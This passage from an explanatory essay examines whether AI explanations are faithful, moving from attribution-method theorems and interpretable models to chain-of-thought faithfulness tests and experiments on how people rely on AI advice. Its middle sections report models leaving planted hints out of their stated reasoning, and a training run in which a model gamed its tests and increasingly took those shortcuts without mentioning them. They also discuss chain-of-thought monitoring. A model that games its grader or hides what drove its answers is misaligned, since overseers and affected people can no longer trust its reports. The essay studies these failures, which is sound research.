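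Suppose the correct outputs are detailed images that need programs of a million bits on average, and the AI's performance term is 200,000 bits. Ignoring the small terms, a completely faithful explanation then needs about 800,000 bits. At seven bits per character, that is about 114,000 characters, or roughly 20,000 words. A repetitive explanation of that length might be easy to follow, but it could be shortened, and the inequality rules out a shorter version.

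The inequality places almost no limit on explanations of a single loan refusal, because the output is one word, which a very short program can print. Even the statement "the model refuses this application" would count as completely faithful, because it reproduces the output, although it gives no cause. The result matters more for systems that write text or draw pictures. It can also apply to an explanation of a whole scoring model, if one treats thousands of applications as a single long input, or to an explanation that has to reproduce a model's internal states.

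Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should assume that explanations will always be incomplete, and they recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. But their proof covers only completely faithful explanations, and they leave partly faithful ones to future work. A page of text might capture 99% of what a model does or very little, and the inequality doesn't establish which. It also doesn't establish whether the missing part would include the mistakes that a loan officer most needs to catch. The proof therefore doesn't rule out Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to grade explanations by how faithful they are.

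### Rudin's case for interpretable models

One way to avoid the conflict is to use a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for such models in 2019, arguing that high-stakes decisions should use no other kind. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be equivalent to it, so the black box would be unnecessary. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and the person reading it can't tell which ones.

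The theorems support part of her case. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP becomes informative for decision trees once the user knows a limit on their depth, but a person can simply read a tree with three or four levels. Explanations of this kind therefore work best for models that people can understand without them. However, a neural network whose output changes only gradually may be impossible to read and still have informative explanations.

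Rudin argues that for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as income and repayment history, simple models are often about as accurate as complicated ones, despite the usual objection that interpretable models are less accurate. A lender can easily check this by training both. The lender has little excuse for using the complicated model if the simple one does as well, and otherwise at least learns how many more mistaken refusals the simple one would make.

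Her advice seems harder to apply to language models. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) shares her objections but writes that "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree". He adds that an applicant who disputes a SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation of the model, not the decision itself. He proposes to let the language model read documents but not decide. In his welfare benefits example, it extracts facts such as employment status, income and residency. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and probabilities drawn up in advance by experts, then does the reasoning and sends inconsistent facts back for rechecking. A claimant could challenge a particular link in the diagram. But the diagram is only as reliable as the facts it receives, and Leonelli calls the translation from language into variables the most uncertain part of his design. He has so far described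 the design only as a concept.

The company Guide Labs has tried to make the language model itself more interpretable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts, such as topics and styles, and built a layer of concepts into the model just before its output. The score of each possible next word is then exactly

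sum of the concepts' contributions + a remainder

A user can see which concepts made a word more likely, strengthen or weaken one, and watch the output change. Unlike a post-hoc method, this approach describes quantities the model uses in its final step.

Madsen and colleagues measured the concept layer's effect on performance by training smaller models with and without it, using amounts of computing power that varied about a thousandfold. The layer slightly changed the rate at which models improved, and they found no sign of a penalty that grew with model size. The layer makes up about 4% of Steerling's parameters and would make up less than 1% in the largest models.

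The finished model's scores are less impressive than those trends. It averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, against 48.2% to 67.3% for six ordinary models of similar size. After training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on a set of six tests, against 27.9% to 55.4% for five others. Madsen and colleagues call this competitive because they used much less computing power than most of the other developers. That is fair, but the difference in computing power means the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the concept layer. The model does show that an interpretable language model of useful size can be built, but not yet that one could match the best.

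Steerling is also only partly interpretable, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. The concept layer accounts for 89% of the output by their measure, but this figure includes "unknown" concepts that the model formed by itself and that had no human label during training. The network that determines which concepts are active is as opaque as any other. Labels can also be incomplete. In their example, a concept called "sports" might also carry information about gender. Its contribution would then be numerically correct, but the user would misunderstand what had influenced the answer. In a lending system, a harmless-sounding label could hide discrimination.

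Steerling uses Integrated Gradients to rank the words in a prompt. Its baseline is a symbol that the model has learned to treat as a missing word, which makes it more meaningful to ask what would happen without a given word. But Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem still applies to Integrated Gradients, even with a sensible baseline.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Even a reason that describes exactly how a model made its decision may depend on which model the lender happened to train. For example, a lender could assess 1,000 hypothetical borrowers with either of two models, both simple enough for anyone to understand. Model A refuses people with low incomes, and model B refuses people who have recently moved.

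| Borrowers | Number | Defaulted | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, recent move | 200 | 150 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Low income, no recent move | 50 | 25 | Refuse | Approve |
| Higher income, recent move | 50 | 25 | Approve | Refuse |
| Higher income, no recent move | 700 | 50 | Approve | Approve |

Each model is right in 850 cases, so the lender can't choose between them on accuracy. But the models would make different decisions for 100 people. Both would refuse another 200, model A because of their income and model B because of their move. Both reasons would be true, and either would satisfy Regulation B.

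Researchers call a collection of such models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that these sets are large in practice and that models with almost the same accuracy can give opposite signs to the same input. Separately, researchers testing a single model have found that explanation methods can disagree with each other and that explanations can be deliberately manipulated.

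Interpretable models don't solve the problem, since A and B are both as simple as a model can be. Rudin finds large Rashomon sets encouraging, because a large collection of good models is more likely to contain a simple one. Madsen and colleagues reduce the problem by fixing the list of concepts before training, so that every version of their model uses the same ones, although two versions could still give the same concept different weights.

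The consequences are most serious for someone who acts on the explanation. A man with a low income who has just moved might learn from model A's counterfactual that a higher income would get him the loan. He finds a better job and applies again, but the lender has since retrained its system, and the resulting model B rejects his application because of the move. The lender could protect him by honouring the original advice for a fixed period. It could also train several equally accurate models before sending any letters, and tell applicants when the reason for a refusal differs between them.

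## Tests of whether a stated reason was the real cause

A proof can show that an explanation method must sometimes mislead people, but not how often it does. To estimate how often, researchers need cases where they already know what caused an output, so they can check whether the explanation identifies that cause. They either plant a cause or measure one. To plant a cause, a tester could train a loan model on records altered so that only the applicant's postcode predicts default. Any faithful explanation of a refusal should then identify the postcode. To measure a cause, the tester changes one input at a time in an ordinary model and records which changes affect the decision.

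Planting a cause leaves little doubt about the right answer, but planted causes are usually simpler and stronger than those in a real system. A method could therefore pass the test and still fail on real applicants. Measurement works on real cases but finds only the causes that the tester thought to change.

### Heat maps and feature attributions

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heat maps of photographs depend on the model. They replaced a trained image classifier's learned parameters with random numbers and drew the maps again. The scrambled model could no longer recognise anything, so its maps should have looked very different. Some methods did produce very different maps, but the maps from others, such as Guided Backpropagation, hardly changed because these methods mostly traced edges in the photograph. Someone who saw the outline of a bird beside the answer "bird"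 would probably have thought it a good reason, even though a model with random parameters produced almost the same outline.

This test can expose a bad method, but passing it doesn't prove that a method is good. Although a map that changes with the parameters must depend on them somehow, it may still highlight the wrong part of the photograph.

Practitioners often notice a problem without running a test, when two methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to one prediction, and 21 (84%) had often run into disagreement. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan, and another in which it counted against refusal. This person would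 trust the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second. Choosing this way is risky, because if the model really did favour bankrupt applicants, the sensible explanation was false and hid a fault that the other one revealed.

Krishna and colleagues proposed several measures of disagreement. The simplest is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations, A and B, have in common:

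|top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

Suppose one method ranks the top three inputs behind an applicant's refusal as income, debts and recent inquiries, and another ranks them as time at address, income and recent inquiries. The lists share two of three inputs, so the score is 2/3. A stricter measure counts only inputs that have the same rank in both lists. Recent inquiries is the only one, so the score falls to 1/3.

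Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. The researchers also showed conflicting pairs of explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Disagreement between two explanations doesn't show which one is wrong, or whether either is. LIME and SHAP measure different things, so their explanations can look incompatible and both be correct. Agreement doesn't prove that the explanations are correct, since two methods with the same weakness will make the same mistake.

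Explanations can be made misleading on purpose. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built discriminatory models for which the explanation methods LIME and SHAP gave harmless-looking reasons. Both methods rely on a model's output for artificial applicants, which the model can treat differently from real ones.

In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model judges different groups by the same reasoning, even if nobody is trying to hide anything. Whether an applicant's group affected how the model judged her is a causal question, and data on past decisions can't answer it without assumptions about what causes what. This seems right for an auditor who sees only explanations. An auditor with access to the model could change the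 applicant's recorded group and run the model again, without using an explanation method. But this check would miss a model that used a stand-in for the group, such as a postcode.

The older studies found failures in particular methods. Günther and colleagues have since proved theorems that give a general reason for many of these failures: a flexible model can produce the same explanation and behave differently elsewhere. Several recent studies instead test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. This standard applies equally to heat maps, lists of numbers and text. Much of the newer work concerns the reasoning that language models write before they answer.

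### Hints planted in the question

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether language models' explanations would mention a cause planted in the prompt. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter on the next question even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

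Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test of newer models trained to reason at length. The researchers asked questions with and without a hint, such as the answer itself. In the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, they counted how often the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

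These percentages are easy to misread. Suppose a hint changes a model's answer to 200 of 1,000 questions, and the model acknowledges the hint in 50 of those 200 cases. The score is 25%, but this doesn't mean that three quarters of the model's reasoning is false. The score also excludes the other 800 chains of thought, which may be better or worse.

The scores also vary widely between models. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%. A model's family and training predicted its score better than its size did. Scores also depended on the kind of hint, and models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

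Part of this variation comes from how researchers classify cases. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints in which a professor favours an answer, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than they would have by chance.

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that a hint had suggested, searching the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint.

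| Hint-related words in the reasoning | Hint-related words in the answer | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 48 | 0.5% |
| No | No | 1,236 | 11.8% |

A user who saw only the answer would have found no trace of the hint in two thirds of these cases, compared with about an eighth for an auditor who saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme case, with hint-related words in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its 819 answers. A deployer that passes on only the final text may therefore unintentionally withhold the most informative part of the output.

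These figures are rough. The search terms include ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which a model may write for other reasons, and the search misses paraphrases of the hint. The 10,506 cases may also include mistakes that a model would have made without any hint. For the professor hints, a language model that judged the full reasoning found an acknowledgement in 53.9% of cases, while the word search found related words in all but 2.4%, possibly because the reasoning can mention the professor without attributing the answer to the professor's opinion.

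A hint test examines only one kind of influence. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If other models behave similarly, a test that uses only misleading hints could make a model look much more open than it normally is. Zaman and Srivastava, cited by Barez and colleagues, warn that these tests can also overstate unfaithfulness. For example, a hint might only lead a model to recheck a calculation, and the chain of thought might set out the new calculation correctly without mentioning the hint.

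### Changes to the reasoning text

Researchers use hint tests to find causes that the model left out of its explanation. To test whether the steps it did write affect the answer, they change one step and see whether the answer changes.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. If the model still reached the right answer, the faulty step had not determined the result. If it built on the error and got the answer wrong, its answer depended on the written steps. They ran this test more than 21,000 times on Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model.

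| Test questions | Correct answers without interference | Errors that led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General and professional knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Harder reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The written steps seemed to matter more on tasks that were harder for the model. On school mathematics, the model nearly always reached the right answer despite the error in the steps, usually without mentioning it. It could apparently work out the answer regardless of the written steps.

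But Jia and Mu had changed numbers and operators in the mathematics problems and inserted false statements in the other two sets, so the kind of error might have explained the gap. To check this, they tried false statements on school mathematics, and 6.5% led to a wrong answer. They also changed numbers in a harder arithmetic task, and 64.5% of those changes led to a wrong answer. They attribute almost all the variation to difficulty. But the kind of error also seems to matter, because false statements in the harder arithmetic task had earlier led to a wrong answer less than a quarter of the time.

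The results have other explanations too, since a model that has to continue a hard task from the middle may make a new mistake. Jia and Mu checked for this and found that wrong continuations reused more of the inserted words than continuations that ignored the error, which suggests that the errors did have an effect. A low figure is also ambiguous, because a model that corrects the error has used the text, while a model that ignores it may not have. These cases were hard to tell apart, and the share of ignored errors ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the instructions Jia and Mu gave to the language model that sorted them.

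Models also make such corrections without any interference. In an example that Barez and colleagues take from earlier work, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 cm, then a few lines later adds up the sides using the correct value, 13 cm. The 13 must have come from something other than the written calculation. A careful reader can find a slip like this without access to the model, but would not learn how the model got the correct number.

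Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of steps without introducing errors. They stopped a model's reasoning at each step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where s is the question and the text so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model reaches its original answer from s, and Q(s, a) is the same probability once it has written a.

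In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again, which had no effect on the probability. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of a particular point, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94% because it had found a wrong sign. The two sentences look equally important. Language models that had to pick out the important steps from the text alone did better than a simple baseline but far worse than the data allowed. With special training they became fairly good at this for reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, but remained poor for reasoning that ended in a right one. A loan officer who reads a correct-looking chain of thought may therefore be unable to tell which steps mattered.

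This measure misses necessary steps that the model would have written anyway. If every continuation of the triangle problem includes the calculation of the 13 cm side, writing it down doesn't change the probability of reaching the answer, so the measure gives that step zero importance, even though the model might not get the answer without it. Du and colleagues also found that larger models, and models in a "thinking" mode, improved mainly because more problems had a high chance of success from the first step. They take this to mean that such problems are effectively solved before the reasoning begins. But the model still wrote out its reasoning in each of the 50 continuations, so the result doesn't establish that it could have solved the problems without doing so.

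### A television show at the top of the list

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for causes in ordinary use instead of planting them. They ran models 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An AI investigator picked out surprising behaviour, edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. Each investigation cost one or two dollars.

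In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 runs. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 runs, so the names had caused the error. A code comment explaining what the parameters really did hardly helped.

In another case, an investigator asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a short story about them. The model chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and wrote in its chain of thought that the show "was a big hit, so that's a good one". The investigator then moved the show to different positions in the list. The model chose it in 30 of 30 runs when it was first and in 4 of 30 when it was last.

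The show was equally famous in both positions, so fame can't explain the difference, and a gap of 26 runs in 30 is far too large to be luck. A model that picked two of the 14 shows at random would pick any particular one in a seventh of its runs, or about 4 in 30, so the hit show did no better than chance when it was in last position.

Fame may still have had some influence, perhaps by partly offsetting a disadvantage of being last. To separate the two causes, a tester could put an obscure show first. If the model chose that show in all 30 runs, position alone would be enough to explain the choice. If the model chose it in only 4, the model would favour the first show only when it was famous, and its stated reason would be incomplete rather than false.

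The same fault would do more harm if the list contained job applicants. An employer might read that a candidate stood out for her experience, when the model had picked her because her CV came first. The employer would discover this by shuffling the CVs and running the model again, not by reading the reasoning more closely.

The method can't show how often models give false reasons, because the investigator looks for surprising behaviour and Karvonen and colleagues present the cases of unfaithful reasoning as examples. An investigation may also miss a cause that nobody thought to test, and an edit may change two things at once. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out many such edits, and they treat only the measured effects of the edits as the truth, not the investigator's written explanations.

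They used these measured effects to test three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and predicted whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour, either from the text alone or with one of the tools. None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools usually detected both the edited detail and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other.

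Other researchers have had more success examining a model's internals. Barez and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table of approximate sums, but when asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits, the method taught in schools. This kind of inspection can find a shortcut even when nothing in the model's text contradicts its explanation, but each example takes a lot of skilled work.

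Asking a model to explain itself afterwards didn't help prediction either. Karvonen and colleagues gave models' own explanations to other models, which predicted the effects of edits no better than from the conversation alone. Training on the results of investigations made the explanations more specific and confident, but they were often wrong, and they helped weak predictors while misleading strong ones. Training worked much better when the model only had to answer yes or no to whether a particular edit would change its behaviour. It then improved even on hint tests it hadn't been trained on. This is a modest advance, because someone has to think of the right edit first, and anyone with access to the model could then try it directly.

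### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can also make a chain of thought less faithful. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut meant earning a good grade without doing the task properly, such as making a program pass its tests without fixing it. The penalty therefore discouraged the model from writing about shortcuts, whether or not it took them.

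Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small run that was not part of any production model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

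If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, it mentioned about 89 and left out about 11. If shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, there were 126 at the end, of which it mentioned about 80 and left out about 46. On these assumptions, the number of unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled, while the number mentioned fell by about 10%. The 61% fall would then mostly mean that the model wrote less about the shortcuts it did mention. A developer who counted the terms would have concluded that the problem was shrinking when it was growing.

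In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the amount of writing about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the fall, although the evidence comes from only two runs. The true share of silent shortcuts may be higher than 36.4%, because shortcuts that leave no recognisable sign in the solution aren't counted.

Google gives the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. It published the report alongside a shorter safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Even without such penalties, however, models may leave out what influenced their answers. According to Young's summary of Anthropic's 2025 research, models that learned during training to exploit hints for a better grade mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Cheng adds that Gemini models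 are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their chains of thought. A model with that ability could presumably learn to leave things out more easily.

### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

Barez and colleagues conclude from results like these that a chain of thought is not an explanation unless someone has verified it, and they worry that researchers and developers rely on it anyway. They had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods, and 21.7% depended on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's reasoning. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did. The practice is clearly not rare, though these numbers are small and the classifier read excerpts instead of whole papers.

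Others reply that the text can be useful without being complete. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI have argued that someone monitoring a model needs signs of dangerous behaviour, which a chain of thought can contain even if it doesn't match the internal calculation. Du and colleagues cite two other 2025 works, one by Scott Emmons and colleagues and one by METR, which hold that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. If a model can't do a long calculation internally, it has to write down intermediate results, which a reader can see.

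Several of the tests support this reply. In Jia and Mu's experiments, errors in the text had more effect on harder tasks. In Du and colleagues' work, the hardest competition problems almost always had at least one step that changed the likely answer, while easier problems had fewer such steps. Karvonen and colleagues found that an AI predicted the effects of edits better when it could read a chain of thought. It scored 0.87 with a chain of thought and 0.81 when predicting a model that wrote no reasoning, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The two scores come from different sets of behaviour, so the reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

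Jia and Mu are more pessimistic about monitoring. They argue that the model's text gives a monitor no useful information on easy tasks, and that on hard tasks an error spreads before a monitor can intervene. Their claim about hard tasks seems too strong, because a monitor could read the whole text and stop the model before anyone acts on its answer.

Barez and colleagues also recommend keeping chains of thought for monitoring and communication, so the two sides differ mainly over how much a reader may infer from them. Even a text that the model needs can leave out an important cause. The model that used the false hint about the triangle's perimeter may have needed its written steps to find the third side, but still copied the final number from the hint. Reading the text is therefore a reasonable way to catch a model that is planning something harmful over many steps, but a much weaker basis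 for telling an applicant why she didn't get a loan.

A language model may not need to write out its reasoning to decide on a loan application. A lender could check this by running the model on 1,000 past applications, first with reasoning switched on and then with it switched off. If 970 decisions were the same, the written reasoning probably made no difference to most of them. The stated reasons might still be true, because a model can describe a cause correctly without relying on the description. To find out, the lender would have to change the inputs the model named, run it again and see whether the decisions changed.

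## Experiments with lay users

Even if a lender runs these checks and finds that its stated reasons are the real ones, a loan officer who reads them may still uphold mistaken refusals along with justified ones. Researchers run experiments to find out how people use explanations. Most participants are members of the public who sign up online and earn a few dollars.

### The standard experiment

Each participant makes a series of judgments, such as whether a product review is positive or negative, with advice from an AI. Software assigns participants to groups at random. One group sees only the advice, and another also sees an explanation. If the groups are large and behave differently, the explanation is almost certainly the cause. The researchers know the right answers and make sure some of the advice is wrong, either by choosing cases the AI got wrong or by writing the advice themselves.

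Researchers can then count how often each group accepts right and wrong advice, and how many final answers are correct. If participants answer once before they see the advice, researchers can also count changes of mind. Many studies add a trust questionnaire, and some ask participants to guess what the AI will recommend. Buçinca, Lin, Gajos and Glassman reported in 2020 that results from such guessing tests did not predict results from tests with actual decisions.

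The AI's accuracy also affects what these experiments can show. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions. In almost all of them, the AI alone would have done better still. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help about 75%. Participants could have scored higher just by following the AI's advice more often, so the improvement doesn't show that they had learned to recognise wrong advice. A fairer test uses an AI that is about as accurate as the participants.

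### Empty and misleading explanations

In a psychology experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first with five pages. When she gave no reason, 60% agreed. When she added that she had to make copies, which was no reason to let her go first, 93% agreed. When she said she was in a rush, 94% agreed.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested empty explanations on 30 people with a mock-up of a diet app. Participants had to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Afterwards, two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations,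 compared with nine of those who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, four people in each of the groups with explanations chose it, and nobody in the group without them did.

The evidence is weak. If the explanations had no effect on what people chose for lunch, a gap of four to none between two groups of ten would turn up about 9% of the time. The empty explanations also included a promise that the recommended meals would give the best result, and the four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. The promise may have swayed them more than the word "because". Choosing the salad wasn't a mistake, so the experiment can't show whether the extra trust did any harm.

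In 2020, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani tested misleading explanations of a model that relied on race and gender to recommend which defendants should get bail. People with legal training were much more willing to trust the same model when its explanation left out race and gender and named more acceptable inputs instead.

A poor explanation can also reduce trust. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of how accurate it was. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants who saw bogus explanations followed the AI's advice less often than those who saw none. People seem to judge a system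 partly by how sensible its explanations look. This would be useful only if the explanations looked worse when the advice was wrong.

### Explanations of wrong advice

Bansal and colleagues ran the fairer test with 1,626 people and three tasks. Participants judged 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews, or answered 20 reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right 84% of the time on the reviews and 65% on the questions, close to the accuracy of people working alone in a pilot study. Every assisted group saw the AI's confidence in its answer. Some also saw an explanation, which for the reviews highlighted the words that had counted most.

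On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the AI's advice and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights. The highlights made no significant difference overall because people did better with them when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The law school questions showed the same pattern, even though a person had written those explanations. The result resembles the second row of the hundred-decisions table, where explanations only raised trust.

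Bansal and colleagues also tried showing reasons for both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. Participants then agreed less often with the AI when it was unsure, as intended, but their final scores did not rise significantly. Still, on beer reviews, 70% of those who saw such explanations written by a person called the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

A model that people can read may not solve the problem. In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments in which people estimated property prices with a model's help. Participants who could see a simple model's whole calculation predicted its output better but were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, possibly because they had too much to look at. Rudin's argument for interpretable models depends on someone using the access these models offer, and these participants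 apparently used it to follow the calculation instead of questioning the result.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people in such experiments skip checking when it doesn't seem worth the effort, not because they are gullible. In many earlier tasks, checking the explanation took about as much work as solving the problem, so participants had little reason to do it.

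A simple formula captures the idea. If the AI is wrong with probability e, a check exposes a share s of its errors, and turning a wrong answer into a right one is worth B, then checking is worthwhile when its cost c satisfies

c < e × s × B

Suppose the AI is wrong 20% of the time, checking reveals every error, and a right answer earns ten cents. Checking is then worth an average of two cents per case. The costs in the next table are invented and express effort in money.

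| Task | Cost of checking the advice alone | Cost of checking with the explanation | What a sensible user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 1 cent | 1 cent | Checks either way |
| Large maze | 5 cents | 1 cent | Checks only with the explanation |
| Question about a long text | 4 cents | 4 cents | Accepts the advice unchecked |

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits was the real one, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an answer. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

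In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path reduced overreliance in 50-by-50 mazes but made no difference in 10-by-10 or 25-by-25 mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues had correctly predicted the results for the smallest and largest mazes but had also expected a reduction in the medium ones. Later experiments varied the other terms in the formula. Overreliance fell more when the explanation was a highlighted path than when it was a list of directions such as "left, up, right", which people had to trace for themselves. Overreliance also fell when a right answer earned more money.

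These results show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but mazes are an unusually favourable case. Every wrong suggestion came with a path that went through a wall, which proved the suggestion wrong, so s was 1. A list of the inputs that lowered an applicant's score offers no such proof. It may look equally reasonable for a justified refusal and a mistaken one, which makes s close to zero, and then even a check that takes very little effort isn't worth making.

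The maze and diet app experiments suggest that an explanation helps when it makes errors easier to detect, and that otherwise it makes the system seem competent, so people accept its advice whether it is right or wrong. Several newer experiments bear on one of these two claims.

### Car prices and quiz questions

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000. They answered, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. About half also saw a SHAP explanation listing how the car's features had affected the estimate. The researchers had altered some of the data so that the AI was wrong half the time. On average, participants gave up one right answer for wrong advice and replaced only 0.6 wrong answers with right ones, so the advice made them less accurate overall.

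Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations make an AI seem more transparent, that this increases trust and shifts responsibility onto the AI, and that people then follow more wrong advice. Their data support the first step well. People who saw explanations rated the AI about 0.8 points more transparent on a seven-point scale. The evidence for the rest is weaker. Seeing explanations had a correlation of 0.097 with trust and 0.105 with switching to wrong advice. With 200 people, correlations that small can easily arise by chance. The second amounts to about 0.3 extra wrong switches per person over twelve cars.

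The study's stronger correlations are between questionnaire answers and behaviour. People who described the AI as competent, or held it responsible for the outcome, followed more wrong advice. But the study did not randomly assign these opinions, and participants filled in the questionnaire after the task, so those who had followed the AI might well have called it competent to justify doing so. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that explanations caused overreliance, though it gives no sign that they helped people reject wrong advice.

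Explanations seem to have been more useful in a quiz tournament. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who worked in teams with AI partners. Each team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AIs with confidence scores and written explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams were right 43% of the time at first and 82% after seeing the suggestions. An AI picked at random from the two would have been right 59% of the time. Players who had a correct answer gave it up for a wrong suggestion only 1.7% of the time.

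When an explanation cited particular clues from the question, teams abandoned their wrong answers 12% more often. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. An AI explained the method correctly but made an arithmetic error and suggested carbon, with 93% confidence. Boron is number 5 and fluorine number 9, so a player who followed the explanation could work out that the answer was nitrogen, number 7. The team kept its answer of nitrogen and scored.

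This fits the idea that checks help when they take little effort, but Gor and colleagues did not assign the explanations at random. AIs that cite clues may also be better at quizzes, or may cite them more often on easy questions. Players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question's wording, although coherent reasoning was a better guide to whether the AI was right, so a quotation can impress people who don't check it. Players seldom gave explanations as their reason for changing an answer, citing them in about 4% of the decisions that Gor and colleagues coded, compared with 55% for agreement between the AIs.

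For a loan refusal, an explanation of this kind would include evidence. If it cited a missed payment in March, for example, it would show the bank statement for that month. The loan officer could check within seconds whether the payment was missing, whereas an attribution of −34 for payment history gives the officer nothing to look up. But the statement would expose only factual errors, and wouldn't help the officer judge whether one missed payment is a good reason to expect a default.

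### Answering before seeing the advice

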